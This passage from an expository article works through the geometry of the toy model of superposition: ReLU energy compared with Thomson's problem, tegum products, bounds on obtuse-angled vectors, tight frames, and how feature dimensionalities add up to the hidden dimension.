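Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived a closed formula for the one-active loss with arbitrary lengths and biases. Under the same assumptions, their formula reduces to this expression with an extra factor of 1/n, because they average over the features.

Once k is fixed, only the last sum can change. Like Thomson's energy, it is a sum over pairs of points on a sphere, and each pair's contribution depends only on the distance r between the two points. For unit vectors, r² = 2 − 2W_i·W_j, so a pair contributes (1 − r²/2)² when r is at most √2 and zero when r is larger. In the rest of this section, "ReLU energy" means this sum.

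### A repulsion that stops at a right angle

The Coulomb energy of two vectors keeps falling as they move apart, from 1 at 60 degrees to 0.71 at 90 degrees and 0.5 at opposite poles. The ReLU energy is the squared overlap, 0.25, at 60 degrees, and it is zero from 90 degrees onward. Charges therefore always repel each other, but separating two feature vectors by more than 90 degrees doesn't lower their energy any further.

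As a result, small sets of points have many equally good arrangements. The tetrahedron has a ReLU energy of zero, as do the square and any other set of four vectors with no acute angle between any two. With five points in three dimensions, the triangular bipyramid ties with the square pyramid whose base lies on the equator.

The ties end at 2m vectors, the largest number that fits into m dimensions without an acute angle between any two. If we choose one vector u and project the others onto the space perpendicular to it, the projections of v and w have inner product v·w − (u·v)(u·w). Since v·w, u·v and u·w are all at most zero, so is this inner product, and the projections also form no acute angles. Only −u projects to zero, so each step removes one dimension and at most two vectors. The last dimension, a line, has room for two, which gives at most 2m in total. Reaching 2m requires every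 vector to have its opposite in the set, and all the other vectors must then be perpendicular to it. The only such arrangement is the cross-polytope, which for m = 3 is the octahedron.

In the experiment with 400 features in 30 dimensions, the bound allows up to 60 features with no ReLU energy, and each feature added below that limit reduces the one-active loss L_1 by 1/3. The loss is then 120 for 40 features in tetrahedra, 118.3 for 45 in triangles and 113.3 for 60 in antipodal pairs. The one-active loss alone would therefore never produce tetrahedra or triangles, although both appeared in the trained models. It distinguishes between shapes only above two features per dimension, where some angles have to be acute, as in pentagons and square antiprisms.

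### Eight points in three dimensions

Eight points in three dimensions exceed the limit of six, so the ReLU energy can't be zero. Each corner's share is the sum of its squared positive overlaps, which is the squared error found earlier for a lone active feature: 0.333 in a cube and 0.260 in an antiprism with h² = 1/3. Changing the antiprism's height lowers its sum slightly further:

| Arrangement | h² | Squared positive overlaps per corner | Coulomb energy |
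|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.333 | 0.333 | 19.741 |
| Antiprism with equal edges | 0.261 | 0.273 | 19.725 |
| Antiprism with least ReLU energy | 0.308 | 0.255 | 19.676 |
| Antiprism with least Coulomb energy | 0.314 | 0.256 | 19.675 |
| Antiprism with dimensionality 3/8 | 0.333 | 0.260 | 19.682 |

Every antiprism in the table has less Coulomb energy and less ReLU energy than the cube, and both energies are lowest at almost the same height. The cube has only 0.3 per cent more Coulomb energy than the best antiprism, but 30 per cent more ReLU energy. The Coulomb margin is small because the long-range part of that energy is much the same in both shapes and hides most of the difference between near neighbours.

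The comparison covers only the cube and one family of antiprisms, so it does not prove that the antiprism is best among all sets of eight points. The theorem of Kryvonos and colleagues does not prove this either, because it concerns power laws and the logarithm. Cohn and Kumar's general theorem does not apply to the ReLU energy because it requires a completely monotonic function. Such a function must be zero everywhere if it is zero over a whole interval, but the ReLU energy is zero beyond a right angle and positive at smaller angles. The short proof for the simplex does carry over, since the ReLU energy is decreasing and convex in the squared distance. However, the proof does not exclude ties, and the simplex is already known to be optimal because its ReLU energy is zero, the lowest possible value.

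### Free lengths and biases

Charges in Thomson's problem stay on the sphere, but training can also change the lengths of the feature vectors and the biases. For six features in a plane, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives the average loss when one feature is active. With unit lengths and zero biases, this loss is 0.109 for a pentagon that leaves one feature out and 0.167 for a hexagon that stores all six. With the best lengths and biases, the pentagon's loss falls to 0.069 and the hexagon's to 0.048. Comparing energies at fixed lengths can therefore give the wrong number of features to store.

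A bias of −β also changes the form of the energy. A positive inner product g, computed with the vectors' actual lengths, now adds (g − β)³/(3g) to the energy if g exceeds β, and nothing otherwise. With a sufficiently negative bias, only the nearest neighbours still interfere. A spherical code limits the largest inner product, so the bias moves the problem from Thomson's towards Tammes's.

The eight-point example shows this shift. Minimising the formula over a common length and bias gives about 0.062 per corner for the cube and 0.038 for the antiprism, including the distortion of the true signal. On the same scale, the earlier values were 0.333 and 0.255. The best antiprism now has h² ≈ 0.27, close to the 0.261 of the equal-edged antiprism. Its features have dimensionality 0.368, which is hard to distinguish from 3/8 on a plot.

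In the case of 400 features and 30 dimensions, the same calculation decides between shapes that were almost tied:

| Shape filling the 30 dimensions | Features stored | L_1, unit lengths and zero bias | L_1, best common length and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pairs | 60 | 113.3 | 113.3 |
| Pentagons | 75 | 113.1 | 109.5 |
| Square antiprisms | 80 | 113.5 | 107.7 |

With unit lengths and zero biases, the losses of the three shapes differ by less than half a per cent. When lengths and biases can adjust, the antiprism has the lowest loss, followed by the pentagon. Antipodal pairs do not improve because they already reproduce exactly any feature that is active alone.

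### Several active features

The one-active loss, L_1, leaves out the errors that active features cause in one another. Obtuse angles add nothing to L_1, but they add to L_2 because two active features at such an angle partly cancel. If feature values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected squared error when two features are active is 1/3 for an antipodal pair, 1/8 for two corners of a triangle and 0.062 for two corners of a tetrahedron. A feature has one possible partner in an antipodal pair, two in a triangle and three in a tetrahedron, so its share of L_2, counting half the error for each partner, is 0.167, 0.125 and 0.093 respectively.

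The larger simplex is better when features often occur together, but it stores fewer features per dimension. L_1 favours storing more features, and L_2 favours smaller overlaps. This conflict can explain why tetrahedra and triangles appear. The Thomson problem has no such conflict.

The relevant energy can be different again in models that store far more features than they have dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that the loss in this regime is mainly a weighted sum of squared overlaps, so the sign of an overlap doesn't affect it, as in the model of Scherlis and colleagues.

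With many features, the one-active loss works as an approximation only because the trained vectors fall into small groups in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so a feature's readout depends only on the features in its own group. At an activation density of 0.05, an input with 400 features has 20 active ones on average, and fewer than three inputs in a hundred million have exactly one. Within a group of five, however, one active feature is about nine times as likely as two or more, regardless of how many features are active in other groups.

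The same grouping explains why three-dimensional shapes appear in a space with 30 dimensions. The direct analogue of Thomson's problem there would place all the points on a single sphere in 30-dimensional space. Cohn and Kumar note that the natural counterpart of the electrical potential in m dimensions is 1/r^{m−2}, which for m = 30 is 1/r²⁸. Minimizing that energy is much closer to Tammes's problem than to Thomson's, and perpendicular charges would still repel each other. Perpendicular feature vectors, however, do not affect one another, so a network can solve a separate small problem in each subspace.

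## Tegum products

In the trained models, each pair, triangle or pentagon of features has its own subspace, perpendicular to the subspaces of the others. Geometers call a shape built this way a tegum product. The tegum product of two polytopes is the convex hull of both when they lie in perpendicular subspaces and share a centre. According to the reference page *Different Products, occuring with Polytopes*, the word comes from Latin and refers to the hull, which covers the two shapes.

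In a tegum product, the dimensions of the two factors add up, and so do their numbers of corners. *Products of abstract polytopes* (2016), which calls the tegum product the "direct sum", contrasts this with the Cartesian product, which generally has more corners. The tegum product of a triangle and an antipodal pair is the triangular bipyramid, with 3 + 2 = 5 corners, while their Cartesian product is a triangular prism, with 3 × 2 = 6. Both shapes occur in the toy model. The feature vectors point to the corners of the bipyramid, but if one triangle feature and one pole feature are active with value 1, the hidden vector h is a corner of the prism.

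The same construction gives two other solutions to Thomson's problem. A pentagon around the equator and a pair at the poles make a pentagonal bipyramid, and three pairs on perpendicular axes make an octahedron.

| Shape | Factors | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of the features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular bipyramid | Triangle, pair | 5 | 3 | 2/3 (three), 1/2 (two) | 3/5 |
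| Octahedron | Three pairs | 6 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pentagonal bipyramid | Pentagon, pair | 7 | 3 | 2/5 (five), 1/2 (two) | 3/7 |
| Two triangles | Triangle, triangle | 6 | 4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The octahedron is the only uniform polytope in this table. The six corners of the last shape are all equivalent, but its edges have two lengths, √3 within a triangle and √2 between the triangles. In a model with 30 dimensions, uniform polytopes are therefore usually factors of the arrangement rather than the whole arrangement.

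### Why there is no line at 3/5

Vectors in other factors are perpendicular to a feature and add nothing to the denominator of its dimensionality, so the feature has the same dimensionality as it would if its factor were alone. This is why Elhage and colleagues found points at 2/3 and 1/2 for the triangular bipyramid, rather than the line at 3/5 that its five features in three dimensions might suggest.

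Five features in three dimensions could all have dimensionality 3/5 if they were represented by unit vectors spaced evenly around a cone with squared height 1/3, since these vectors fill the space evenly. But neighbouring vectors on the cone have inner product 0.54, so a lone active feature with value 1 causes two false signals of 0.54, compared with none in the bipyramid.

Such a model also has no definite number of bipyramids. If 30 dimensions hold ten triangles and ten pairs, any triangle forms a bipyramid with any pair, so "ten triangles and ten pairs" and "ten bipyramids" describe the same arrangement.

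### Groups without positive interference

For features with no positive interference, classical geometry explains much of why training divides the hidden space. Robert Rankin proved in 1955 that an m-dimensional space holds at most 2m nonzero vectors if no two form an acute angle, and at most m + 1 if every angle exceeds 90 degrees. *Perron and Frobenius meet Carathéodory* (Naszódi and Polyanskii, 2019) gives short proofs of both limits.

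A more detailed version describes how the vectors are arranged as well as how many there can be. If we link any two features whose inner product is not zero, as in the graphs that Elhage and colleagues drew, the features fall into connected groups, and features in different groups are perpendicular. *Hyperorthogonal family of vectors and the associated Gram matrix* (Fuglede, 2014) proves that if no inner product is positive, each group has at most one more vector than the number of dimensions it spans. The resulting inequality was already in Bourbaki's 1968 textbook on Lie groups.

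Fuglede's proof uses the same repeated projection that gives the limit of 2m. Another proof looks at the ways in which the vectors of one group can cancel:

1. Suppose c₁W₁ + … + c_kW_k = 0, where the coefficients are not all zero. Replacing every coefficient by its absolute value cannot increase the squared length of the sum, because no inner product between different vectors is positive. The new sum is therefore also zero.
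2. Suppose one coefficient, c_j, is zero. The inner product of W_j with the new sum is zero, and none of its terms is positive, so every term is zero. Then W_j is perpendicular to all the vectors with non-zero coefficients, which is impossible in a connected group. So every coefficient is non-zero.
3. If the vectors could cancel in two essentially different ways, subtracting a multiple of one from the other would produce a cancellation with a zero coefficient. Step 2 rules this out. The k vectors therefore satisfy at most one linear relation, and they span at least k − 1 dimensions.

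Summing over the groups gives a minimum of k − m groups for k features in m dimensions, if no two features overlap positively. In 30 dimensions, 45 features need at least 15 groups, and 60 need at least 30. Fifteen triangles meet the first limit exactly, and thirty antipodal pairs meet the second. A model must therefore split the space to store more than m + 1 features without positive interference.

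The lemma also explains the missing line. Five vectors in three dimensions need at least two groups, and counting how many vectors each group can hold shows that one group must be an antipodal pair. If the vectors have equal length, the features in that pair have dimensionality 1/2. Any arrangement in which all five features have dimensionality 3/5 must therefore include some positive interference, as the cone does.

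A group with one more vector than dimensions has exactly one linear dependence, up to scaling, and by the steps above all its coefficients can be taken as positive. Two different inputs to the group therefore produce the same hidden vector only if at least one of them has every feature in the group active. In the symmetric case, the group is a regular simplex and the coefficients are equal. Elhage and colleagues likewise describe the simplex as losing only the direction (1, 1, …, 1) of input space, in which all the features change together. They argue that this is the best direction to lose when the features are equally important and sparse.

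### What the lemma does not determine

The lemma sets a minimum number of groups but not their sizes. Forty features fit into 30 dimensions without positive interference either as ten tetrahedra or as nine antipodal pairs and one simplex with 22 features in 21 dimensions. Both arrangements have the same one-active loss.

The errors from two active features do little to separate the sizes. With unit lengths, zero biases and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, two active features with inner product −c have an expected squared error of 2c²/3 − c³/3. Adding this over all the pairs in a simplex gives nearly the same total whatever its size:

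| Simplex | Features | Dimensions | Error summed over all pairs of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 0.370 |
| Next simplex | 5 | 4 | 0.365 |

Each simplex saves one dimension and adds about p²/3 to the expected loss, where p is the activation density. An antipodal pair adds slightly less than the other simplices. A plane can hold three features as a triangle, or as an antipodal pair plus a lone feature at right angles to it. The expected loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8 for the triangle and p²/3 for the pair with the lone feature. On these assumptions the triangle is worse at every density, although triangles did appear in the trained models.

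Letting the lengths and biases vary changes the comparison for dense features. When all three features are always active, the best linear readout has a loss of 1/12 in either arrangement. But the triangle's readout is sometimes negative, and the ReLU then moves it closer to the true value, which is never negative. This gives the triangle a small advantage when features are dense. The advantage is consistent with the position of the triangles in the experiment, since shapes with more dimensions per feature occur with denser data, but it does not show at what density the triangle becomes better.

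### Dimensionalities below 1/2

The lemma doesn't cover pentagons and square antiprisms, because they have more than 2m features and so must have some positive overlaps.

The same conclusion follows from the dimensionality of a single feature, provided the vectors have equal length. Let u be one feature's unit vector and w_j the others, and suppose no two of the vectors have a positive inner product. Let a_j = −u·w_j, which is at least zero, and let A be the sum of the a_j². The vector y = Σ a_j w_j has squared length at most A, because its cross terms are zero or negative. Its inner product with −u is exactly A. Since −u is a unit vector, this inner product can't exceed the length of y, so A ≤ √A, and therefore A ≤ 1. The dimensionality D_i is 1/(1 + A), so it is at least 1/2.

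A cluster at 2/5 or 3/8 therefore indicates positive interference, which the network needs a negative bias to suppress. Positive interference can also occur without such a cluster, as in the triangle with one reversed vector.

When positive overlaps are present, the lemma does not require the groups to be perpendicular, so it cannot explain why 75 features in 30 dimensions would form 15 pentagons in separate planes instead of spreading out over the whole space.

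### Few large overlaps or many small ones

Jermyn (2022), in the LessWrong post *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, offered a more general reason for splitting. Suppose a model must store n features in m dimensions and can divide the space into G perpendicular subspaces of equal size. With more subspaces, fewer pairs of features overlap, but the overlaps are larger. The best G depends on how steeply the loss rises with the size of an overlap.

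The argument assumes that the loss is a sum over pairs of features, that each pair contributes an amount ℓ depending only on the cosine of the angle between them, that perpendicular pairs contribute nothing, and that larger overlaps cost more. All features are equally important and the model stores all of them. Each subspace holds n/G features, so there are about n²/(2G) overlapping pairs in total. If their typical overlap is ε, the loss is roughly

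L ≈ n² ℓ(ε) / (2G)

To estimate ε, Jermyn used the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about how many nearly perpendicular vectors fit into a space. In its simplest form, M vectors in D dimensions can have overlaps no larger than a constant times √(ln M / D). With M = n/G and D = m/G, the overlap grows roughly as √G. If ℓ grows as ε^α, the exponent α measures how sensitive the loss is to large overlaps. For small α the loss depends on the number of overlapping pairs, which favours many subspaces, while for large α it depends only on the worst overlaps, which favours few.

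Jermyn first minimised this loss with calculus and obtained a formula for the best G. A reader, Aryan Bhatt, noticed that the condition on α was reversed, and that the formula gave more subspaces as α increased, although Jermyn had concluded the opposite. The simplified loss has no minimum at an intermediate G. For α above 2, the point where its derivative vanishes is a maximum.

Jermyn traced the trouble to a missing cubic term. The fuller condition is

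ε²/2 − ε³/3 ≥ 4 ln M / D

which makes overlaps grow faster as the subspaces shrink. With this condition no formula for the best G is available, so Jermyn computed the loss numerically for n = 100,000 and m = 10,000. For values of α up to 2, the loss had its minimum at an intermediate number of subspaces, and the minimum moved towards fewer subspaces as α increased. Slightly above 2, the best choice became a single undivided space. The qualitative story survived, but none of the original mathematics for finding the optimum did.

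With the corrected condition, the calculation supports splitting in general but cannot account for subspaces of one, two or three dimensions, such as those that hold pairs and pentagons. The condition's left side is at most 1/6 for overlaps between 0 and 1, so D must be at least 24 ln M. In Jermyn's numerical example, the smallest possible subspace therefore has about 180 dimensions and contains 1,800 features. The lemma guarantees that a packing exists but does not give the best one, and it is very loose for small sets. It requires 39 dimensions for five vectors, which fit into five dimensions with no overlap.

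Small shapes can be compared exactly without the lemma. If 75 unit vectors fill 30 dimensions evenly, each feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to 75/30 − 1 = 1.5, whatever the arrangement. With fifteen pentagons, this total comes entirely from the four other features in the same pentagon. An idealised alternative divides it equally among the other 74 features, with an overlap of 0.142 for each.

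| Loss per pair | Fifteen pentagons, total per feature | All overlaps equal, total per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the overlap (α = 1) | 2.24 | 10.54 |
| Squared overlap (α = 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth power (α = 4) | 0.875 | 0.030 |

The favored arrangement changes at α = 2, close to the threshold in Jermyn's numerical results. At exactly 2, the arrangement makes no difference, as in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues.

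Where the toy model falls on this scale depends on sparsity. Jermyn argues that when features are very sparse, the loss from inputs with one active feature dominates, and a negative bias removes small overlaps but not large ones, so the model should avoid large overlaps by using fewer, larger subspaces. When features are dense, many overlaps act at once, and the model should use many small subspaces. The trained shapes only partly fit this account. As features become sparser, the subspaces grow from one dimension for pairs to two for pentagons and three for antiprisms, as predicted. But at densities above those that produce pairs, the subspaces shrink as sparsity increases, from three dimensions for tetrahedra to two for triangles. Jermyn's setup cannot reproduce this shrinkage because it fixes the number of stored features, whereas the trained models stored more as sparsity increased.

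Small groups also make it more likely that all the features overlapping with a given one are inactive. At an activation density of 0.05, this happens in 81 per cent of inputs for a pentagon, but in only 2 per cent if each of the 75 features overlaps with all the others. Elhage and colleagues suggested that many simultaneous interferences could increase the loss greatly, and that this might be why the model learns tegum products. For much larger models, though, Guo and colleagues reproduced the trend of the loss with a calculation in which the stored vectors spread over the whole space without dividing into groups.

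### Perpendicular vectors without a partition

In the comments on Jermyn's post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked why the model should use a partition to make many overlaps zero. Jermyn replied that zero overlaps require perpendicular vectors and hence separate subspaces. Nanda then gave a counterexample, which Jermyn accepted. Eight vectors in a plane, 45 degrees apart, include eight perpendicular pairs, but the plane does not split into two lines that contain all eight vectors.

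Nanda also imagined storing 2m features as two sets of m perpendicular vectors, with one set rotated by an arbitrary angle against the other. Every feature then has dimensionality 1/2, the same as in antipodal pairs, so dimensionality alone doesn't distinguish the two arrangements. By the lemma on obtuse angles, 2m vectors with no positive overlaps must form m antipodal pairs. The rotated sets therefore have positive overlaps, which cause false signals that antipodal pairs avoid. For up to 2m features, checking the signs of the overlaps resolves Nanda's objection.

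Jermyn replied that with 60 features in 30 dimensions, a feature in an antipodal pair is perpendicular to 58 others, but a feature in Nanda's rotated sets may be perpendicular to only 29. Jermyn conceded that some other arrangement might do better. Nanda guessed that placing equal numbers of vectors along each of m perpendicular lines gives the most perpendicular pairs. The guess follows from Turán's theorem in graph theory, because no more than m vectors in m dimensions can all be perpendicular to one another.

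That optimum is a tegum product, but its factors are all lines. With more than two features per line, at least two vectors would point the same way, and no decoder could distinguish their features. Counting perpendicular pairs therefore favours a partition but does not explain the planes and three-dimensional subspaces, which Nanda found odd. The explanation has to include the ReLU, since a pentagon keeps its five features distinguishable despite some positive interference.

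### Groups that come from the data

Both arguments concern features that are alike and independent, so which features share a subspace is arbitrary. Real features may already come in groups. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a triangular bipyramid in which rock, paper and scissors form the triangle and heads and tails form the pair, because the two games are unrelated.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, tested the effect of such groups in the toy model. They used 12 hidden dimensions and 40 features, split into two groups of 20. Each group had one active feature, chosen at random, in 75 per cent of inputs and none in the rest. After training, the vectors of the two groups were perpendicular, while vectors within a group overlapped. Each group occupied five dimensions, and the model left only about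 6 per cent of the variance unexplained.

Features from the same group never occur together in these data, so they cannot distort one another's values. But both groups have an active feature in 56 per cent of inputs, so any overlap between the groups would add errors in many of them. The trained model left two of its 12 dimensions unused. Its groups, each with 20 features in five dimensions, are far larger than a pentagon or an antiprism, so perpendicular subspaces can form without these small shapes inside them.

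## Tight frames and why the fractions add up

Elhage and colleagues observed that the feature dimensionalities seemed to add up to the number of hidden dimensions when the features were packed efficiently. The sum can never exceed that number, and it equals it only for one family of arrangements. The proof of both facts uses a matrix that describes how the feature vectors fill the hidden space.

### The frame operator

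The Gram matrix WᵀW lists the overlaps between features. Multiplying the same two matrices in the other order gives the frame operator, a matrix with m rows and m columns:

F = WWᵀ = Σ_j W_j W_jᵀ

For any direction u of length 1, uᵀFu = Σ_j (u·W_j)². This is the sum of the squared projections of all the feature vectors on u, which is exactly what the denominator of D_i contains when u is the direction of feature i. Feature dimensionality is therefore

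D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / (W_iᵀ F W_i)

Ivanov and colleagues prefer F to the Gram matrix WᵀW because F does not depend on the order of the features. Shuffling the columns of W scrambles the rows and columns of WᵀW, so the separate groups of features are no longer visible as blocks. Rotating the hidden space, however, changes the entries of F but not those of the Gram matrix.

Neither operation changes the eigenvalues. An eigenvector of F is a non-zero vector v that F only rescales, so Fv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, together with the zero vector, form an eigenspace. Different eigenspaces of F are perpendicular. F and WᵀW have the same non-zero eigenvalues.

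The triangular bipyramid makes a small example. In the matrix given earlier, with a triangle in the first two coordinates and a pair on the third, the three rows are perpendicular and their squared lengths are 3/2, 3/2 and 2. The frame operator is therefore

| | first | second | third |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 3/2 | 0 | 0 |
| second | 0 | 3/2 | 0 |
| third | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When a triangle of unit-length features lies in a plane perpendicular to the line of an antipodal pair, the frame operator has eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the line. The reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities of the triangle's features and the pair's features. The three features at 2/3 and the two at 1/2 add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

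A set of vectors is a tight frame if its frame operator F is λ times the identity on the space they span, which means that their squared projections onto any unit vector in that space sum to λ. The triangle and the pair are each tight frames, but the bipyramid as a whole is not, because its squared projections sum to 2 in the vertical direction and 3/2 in horizontal directions. The diagonal of F sums to the total squared length of the vectors, so a tight frame in d dimensions has λ = Σ‖W_i‖²/d. For k unit vectors this is k/d, which gives the earlier rule D_i = d/k. The vectors of a tight frame can also differ in length, in which case D_i = ‖W_i‖²/λ.

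### Why the sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions

Two unit vectors 45 degrees apart in a plane have a squared overlap of 1/2, so each feature has dimensionality 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The total is 4/3, less than the plane's two dimensions. The shortfall comes from reading each feature along its own vector, which picks up part of the other feature. Reading the first feature along a direction perpendicular to the second vector would remove the interference.

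Fred Zhang, then a PhD student at Berkeley, made the relevant connection in a comment published with the 2022 paper. Numerical analysts use a quantity called the leverage score to measure how much one row or column matters to a matrix. For feature i it is

τ_i = max over unit vectors x of (W_i·x)² / Σ_j (W_j·x)²

The ratio is feature i's share of the sum of all squared projections onto x, and τ_i is the largest such share over all directions x. When x is feature i's own direction, the ratio equals D_i, so D_i ≤ τ_i for every feature.

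Zhang compared the two quantities only for vectors spread out roughly evenly, where they are nearly equal, and noted that leverage scores always add up to the rank of W (the number of dimensions that the feature vectors span). Ivanov and colleagues give a full proof using the formula τ_i = W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i. F has an inverse when the feature vectors span the whole hidden space. When they do not, the same steps work inside the subspace they span.

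1. Let F^½ be the symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues whose square is F. Then W_i·x is the inner product of F^−½W_i and F^½x.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a squared inner product is at most the product of the two squared lengths. Here this means (W_i·x)² ≤ (W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i)(xᵀFx). Since xᵀFx = Σ_j (W_j·x)², the ratio in the leverage score is never more than W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i. It reaches this value when x points along F⁻¹W_i.
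3. The sum of W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i over all features equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of F⁻¹ Σ_i W_iW_iᵀ. This matrix is F⁻¹F, the identity, and its trace is m.

Together these steps give Σ D_i ≤ Σ τ_i = m.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, D_i is the share of x_i's variance that a readout along W_i explains, while the leverage score τ_i is the share that the best linear readout explains. Scherlis and colleagues proposed τ_i as an alternative definition of capacity and suspected that it had this interpretation, but had not checked. The standard formula for linear regression confirms it, because the covariance matrix of h is then proportional to F and the covariance of x_i with h is proportional to W_i. In the example of two vectors at 45 degrees, both leverage scores are 1, since a suitable linear readout recovers both features exactly. The leverage scores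 add up to m for any W of full rank, so their total, unlike the sum of the D_i, doesn't depend on the arrangement.

### When the sum is exactly m

The sum reaches m only if D_i = τ_i for every stored feature. Equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality requires F^½W_i and F^−½W_i to be parallel, so FW_i = λW_i for some λ. Each feature vector must therefore lie in a single eigenspace of F, a property Ivanov and colleagues call spectral localization.

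Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so they do not interfere. Within one eigenspace, only its own features contribute to F, and F multiplies every vector there by λ, so these features form a tight frame. Each has dimensionality ‖W_i‖²/λ, and their dimensionalities add up to the dimension of the eigenspace, which is a whole number. Conversely, the dimensionalities of any collection of tight frames in perpendicular subspaces add up to m.

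Scherlis and colleagues had proved the same result in 2022 in terms of matrices. They call a matrix efficient if its capacities reach the limit, and they showed that the efficient matrices are exactly the "block-semi-orthogonal" ones. Rotating the hidden space and reordering the features turns such a matrix into separate blocks along the diagonal, each with perpendicular rows of equal length.

The two descriptions differ in how finely they divide the features. If a model contains ten triangles of equal size, every triangle has eigenvalue 3/2, so all 30 features belong to one eigenspace with 20 dimensions. In the proof of Scherlis and colleagues, the blocks are the smallest mutually perpendicular groups of features, so each triangle is its own block. Finding these blocks requires the Gram matrix, because the frame operator is the same for the ten triangles as for any other tight frame of 30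 unit vectors in the same 20-dimensional space.

### Near misses and the sweep of 3,200 models

Trained models reach the limit only approximately, so the size of the shortfall matters. Ivanov and colleagues measure it by splitting each feature vector W_i into its components in the different eigenspaces. Each component's share of the total squared length serves as the probability of the corresponding eigenvalue. If E denotes the average under these probabilities, then D_i = ‖W_i‖²/E[λ] and τ_i = ‖W_i‖² E[1/λ]. The values of D_i and τ_i are equal only if W_i lies entirely in one eigenspace.

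A square antiprism with edges of equal length is not a tight frame, because its frame operator has eigenvalue 2.09 in the vertical direction and 2.96 in the horizontal ones. Each feature has 26 per cent of its squared length in the vertical direction and 74 per cent in the horizontal plane. Each feature's leverage score is 3/8 for an antiprism of any height, but its dimensionality here is 0.366. The eight dimensionalities therefore add up to 2.93 instead of 3, a shortfall of 2.3 per cent.

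The sum is insensitive to moderate differences among the eigenvalues. If all the eigenvalues lie between a and b, then D_i is smaller than τ_i by a fraction of at most ((b−a)/(b+a))². Eigenvalues that differ by a factor of 1.5 can reduce the sum by no more than 4 per cent, and a factor of 2 by no more than 11 per cent. So the sum can be within a few per cent of m even when the frame is visibly uneven.

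In the sweep of 3,200 models described earlier, the sum fell slightly short of m at high sparsity. The weight matrices kept their full rank at every sparsity, so the models used every hidden dimension. The shortfall came from features spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues also prove a limit on these features' share of the total leverage. For example, if the sum is at least 99 per cent of m, the features whose D_i falls short of τ_i by 10 per cent or more account for at most a tenth of the total leverage.

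They then tested the relation D_i = ‖W_i‖²/λ on all 3,276,800 features in the sweep. Within each group of features, they fitted a straight line to dimensionality against squared length and compared its slope with 1/λ. The agreement depended strongly on sparsity. Features in the less sparse models stayed closer to single eigenspaces, which the team attributes to stronger interference, while features in the very sparse models were more spread out across eigenspaces. The exact theorem therefore describes the dense and moderately sparse models better than the very sparse ones, where the small shapes can break down.

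### Dimensions as a budget

Total dimensionality is limited, so Scherlis and colleagues asked how a network should divide it among features of unequal importance. At the best allocation, giving slightly more dimensionality to any feature that shares dimensions reduces the loss by the same amount. A feature gets a full dimension if its reduction is still larger than this at D_i = 1, and none if its reduction is smaller even at D_i = 0. The argument assumes only that extra dimensionality never increases the loss and that some weight matrix exists for every permitted allocation.

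Their quadratic model allows an exact solution. The network has to compute Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. With κ for the kurtosis of the features, which grows as they become sparser, the expected loss is

L = (κ−1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_i ‖W_i‖⁴ (1/D_i − 1)

The second sum is the cost of interference. Remarkably, each of its terms depends only on the length and dimensionality of one feature, and not on the details of which features overlap. The gain from a little more dimensionality is 2(‖W_i‖²/D_i)², so at the optimum ‖W_i‖²/D_i has the same value λ for every feature that shares dimensions. For κ above 3, the solution is

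D_i = ((κ−1) v_i/λ − 2) / (κ−3)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The constant λ takes whatever value makes the sum equal to m. A feature gets its own dimension if v_i is at least λ, and the network drops it if v_i is at most 2λ/(κ−1).

Features that are active with probability p, and then spread evenly on both sides of zero, have kurtosis κ = 9/(5p), so sharing dimensions is worthwhile when p is below 0.6. Suppose six such features are represented in three dimensions, with p = 0.05 and therefore κ = 36, and five of them have importance 1. The sixth shares dimensions if its importance is between about 0.09 and 2.3, and at importance 1 it has dimensionality 1/2 like the others. At κ = 3 this range shrinks to a single point, and the sixth feature jumps from being dropped to having its own dimension as its importance passes that point. Below κ = 3, no feature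 shares dimensions.

The solution also explains why this model forms one large block, apart from features that have their own dimension or none. The ratio ‖W_i‖²/D_i equals the same λ for all features that share dimensions, which is the condition for a single tight frame. A tight frame can consist of small perpendicular pieces, but most do not. For 60 equally important features in 30 dimensions, 30 antipodal pairs have exactly the same loss in the quadratic model as any other tight frame of equally long vectors, so the loss does not favour the pairs.

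Scherlis and colleagues suggested that the ReLU model tends to form small blocks because they allow more freedom in the lengths of the vectors. In one large block, the dimensionalities determine the lengths up to a common factor. Separate blocks can each have their own scale, although the dimensionalities in every block must then add up to a whole number. Pentagons and antipodal pairs need different scales. A pentagon whose vectors have squared length 1.45, to offset its bias, has eigenvalue 3.6, whereas a pair of unit vectors has eigenvalue 2. However, this cannot be the whole explanation, because a model with 30 equal antipodal pairs still divides into 30 lines, even though it has only one eigenvalue and gains nothing from separate scales. In that case the sign of the overlaps explains the division, since only antipodal pairs can fit 2m features in m dimensions without positive interference.

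Block size affects how easily someone could interpret the network. With small blocks, one can choose perpendicular axes that each respond to only a few features, but with one large block, every choice of axes mixes many features.

### Full sums without small shapes

The shapes that Elhage and colleagues found divide into tight frames, but so do many arrangements with no recognisable shape. The division therefore doesn't fully describe the shapes, although Ivanov and colleagues present it as a complete description.

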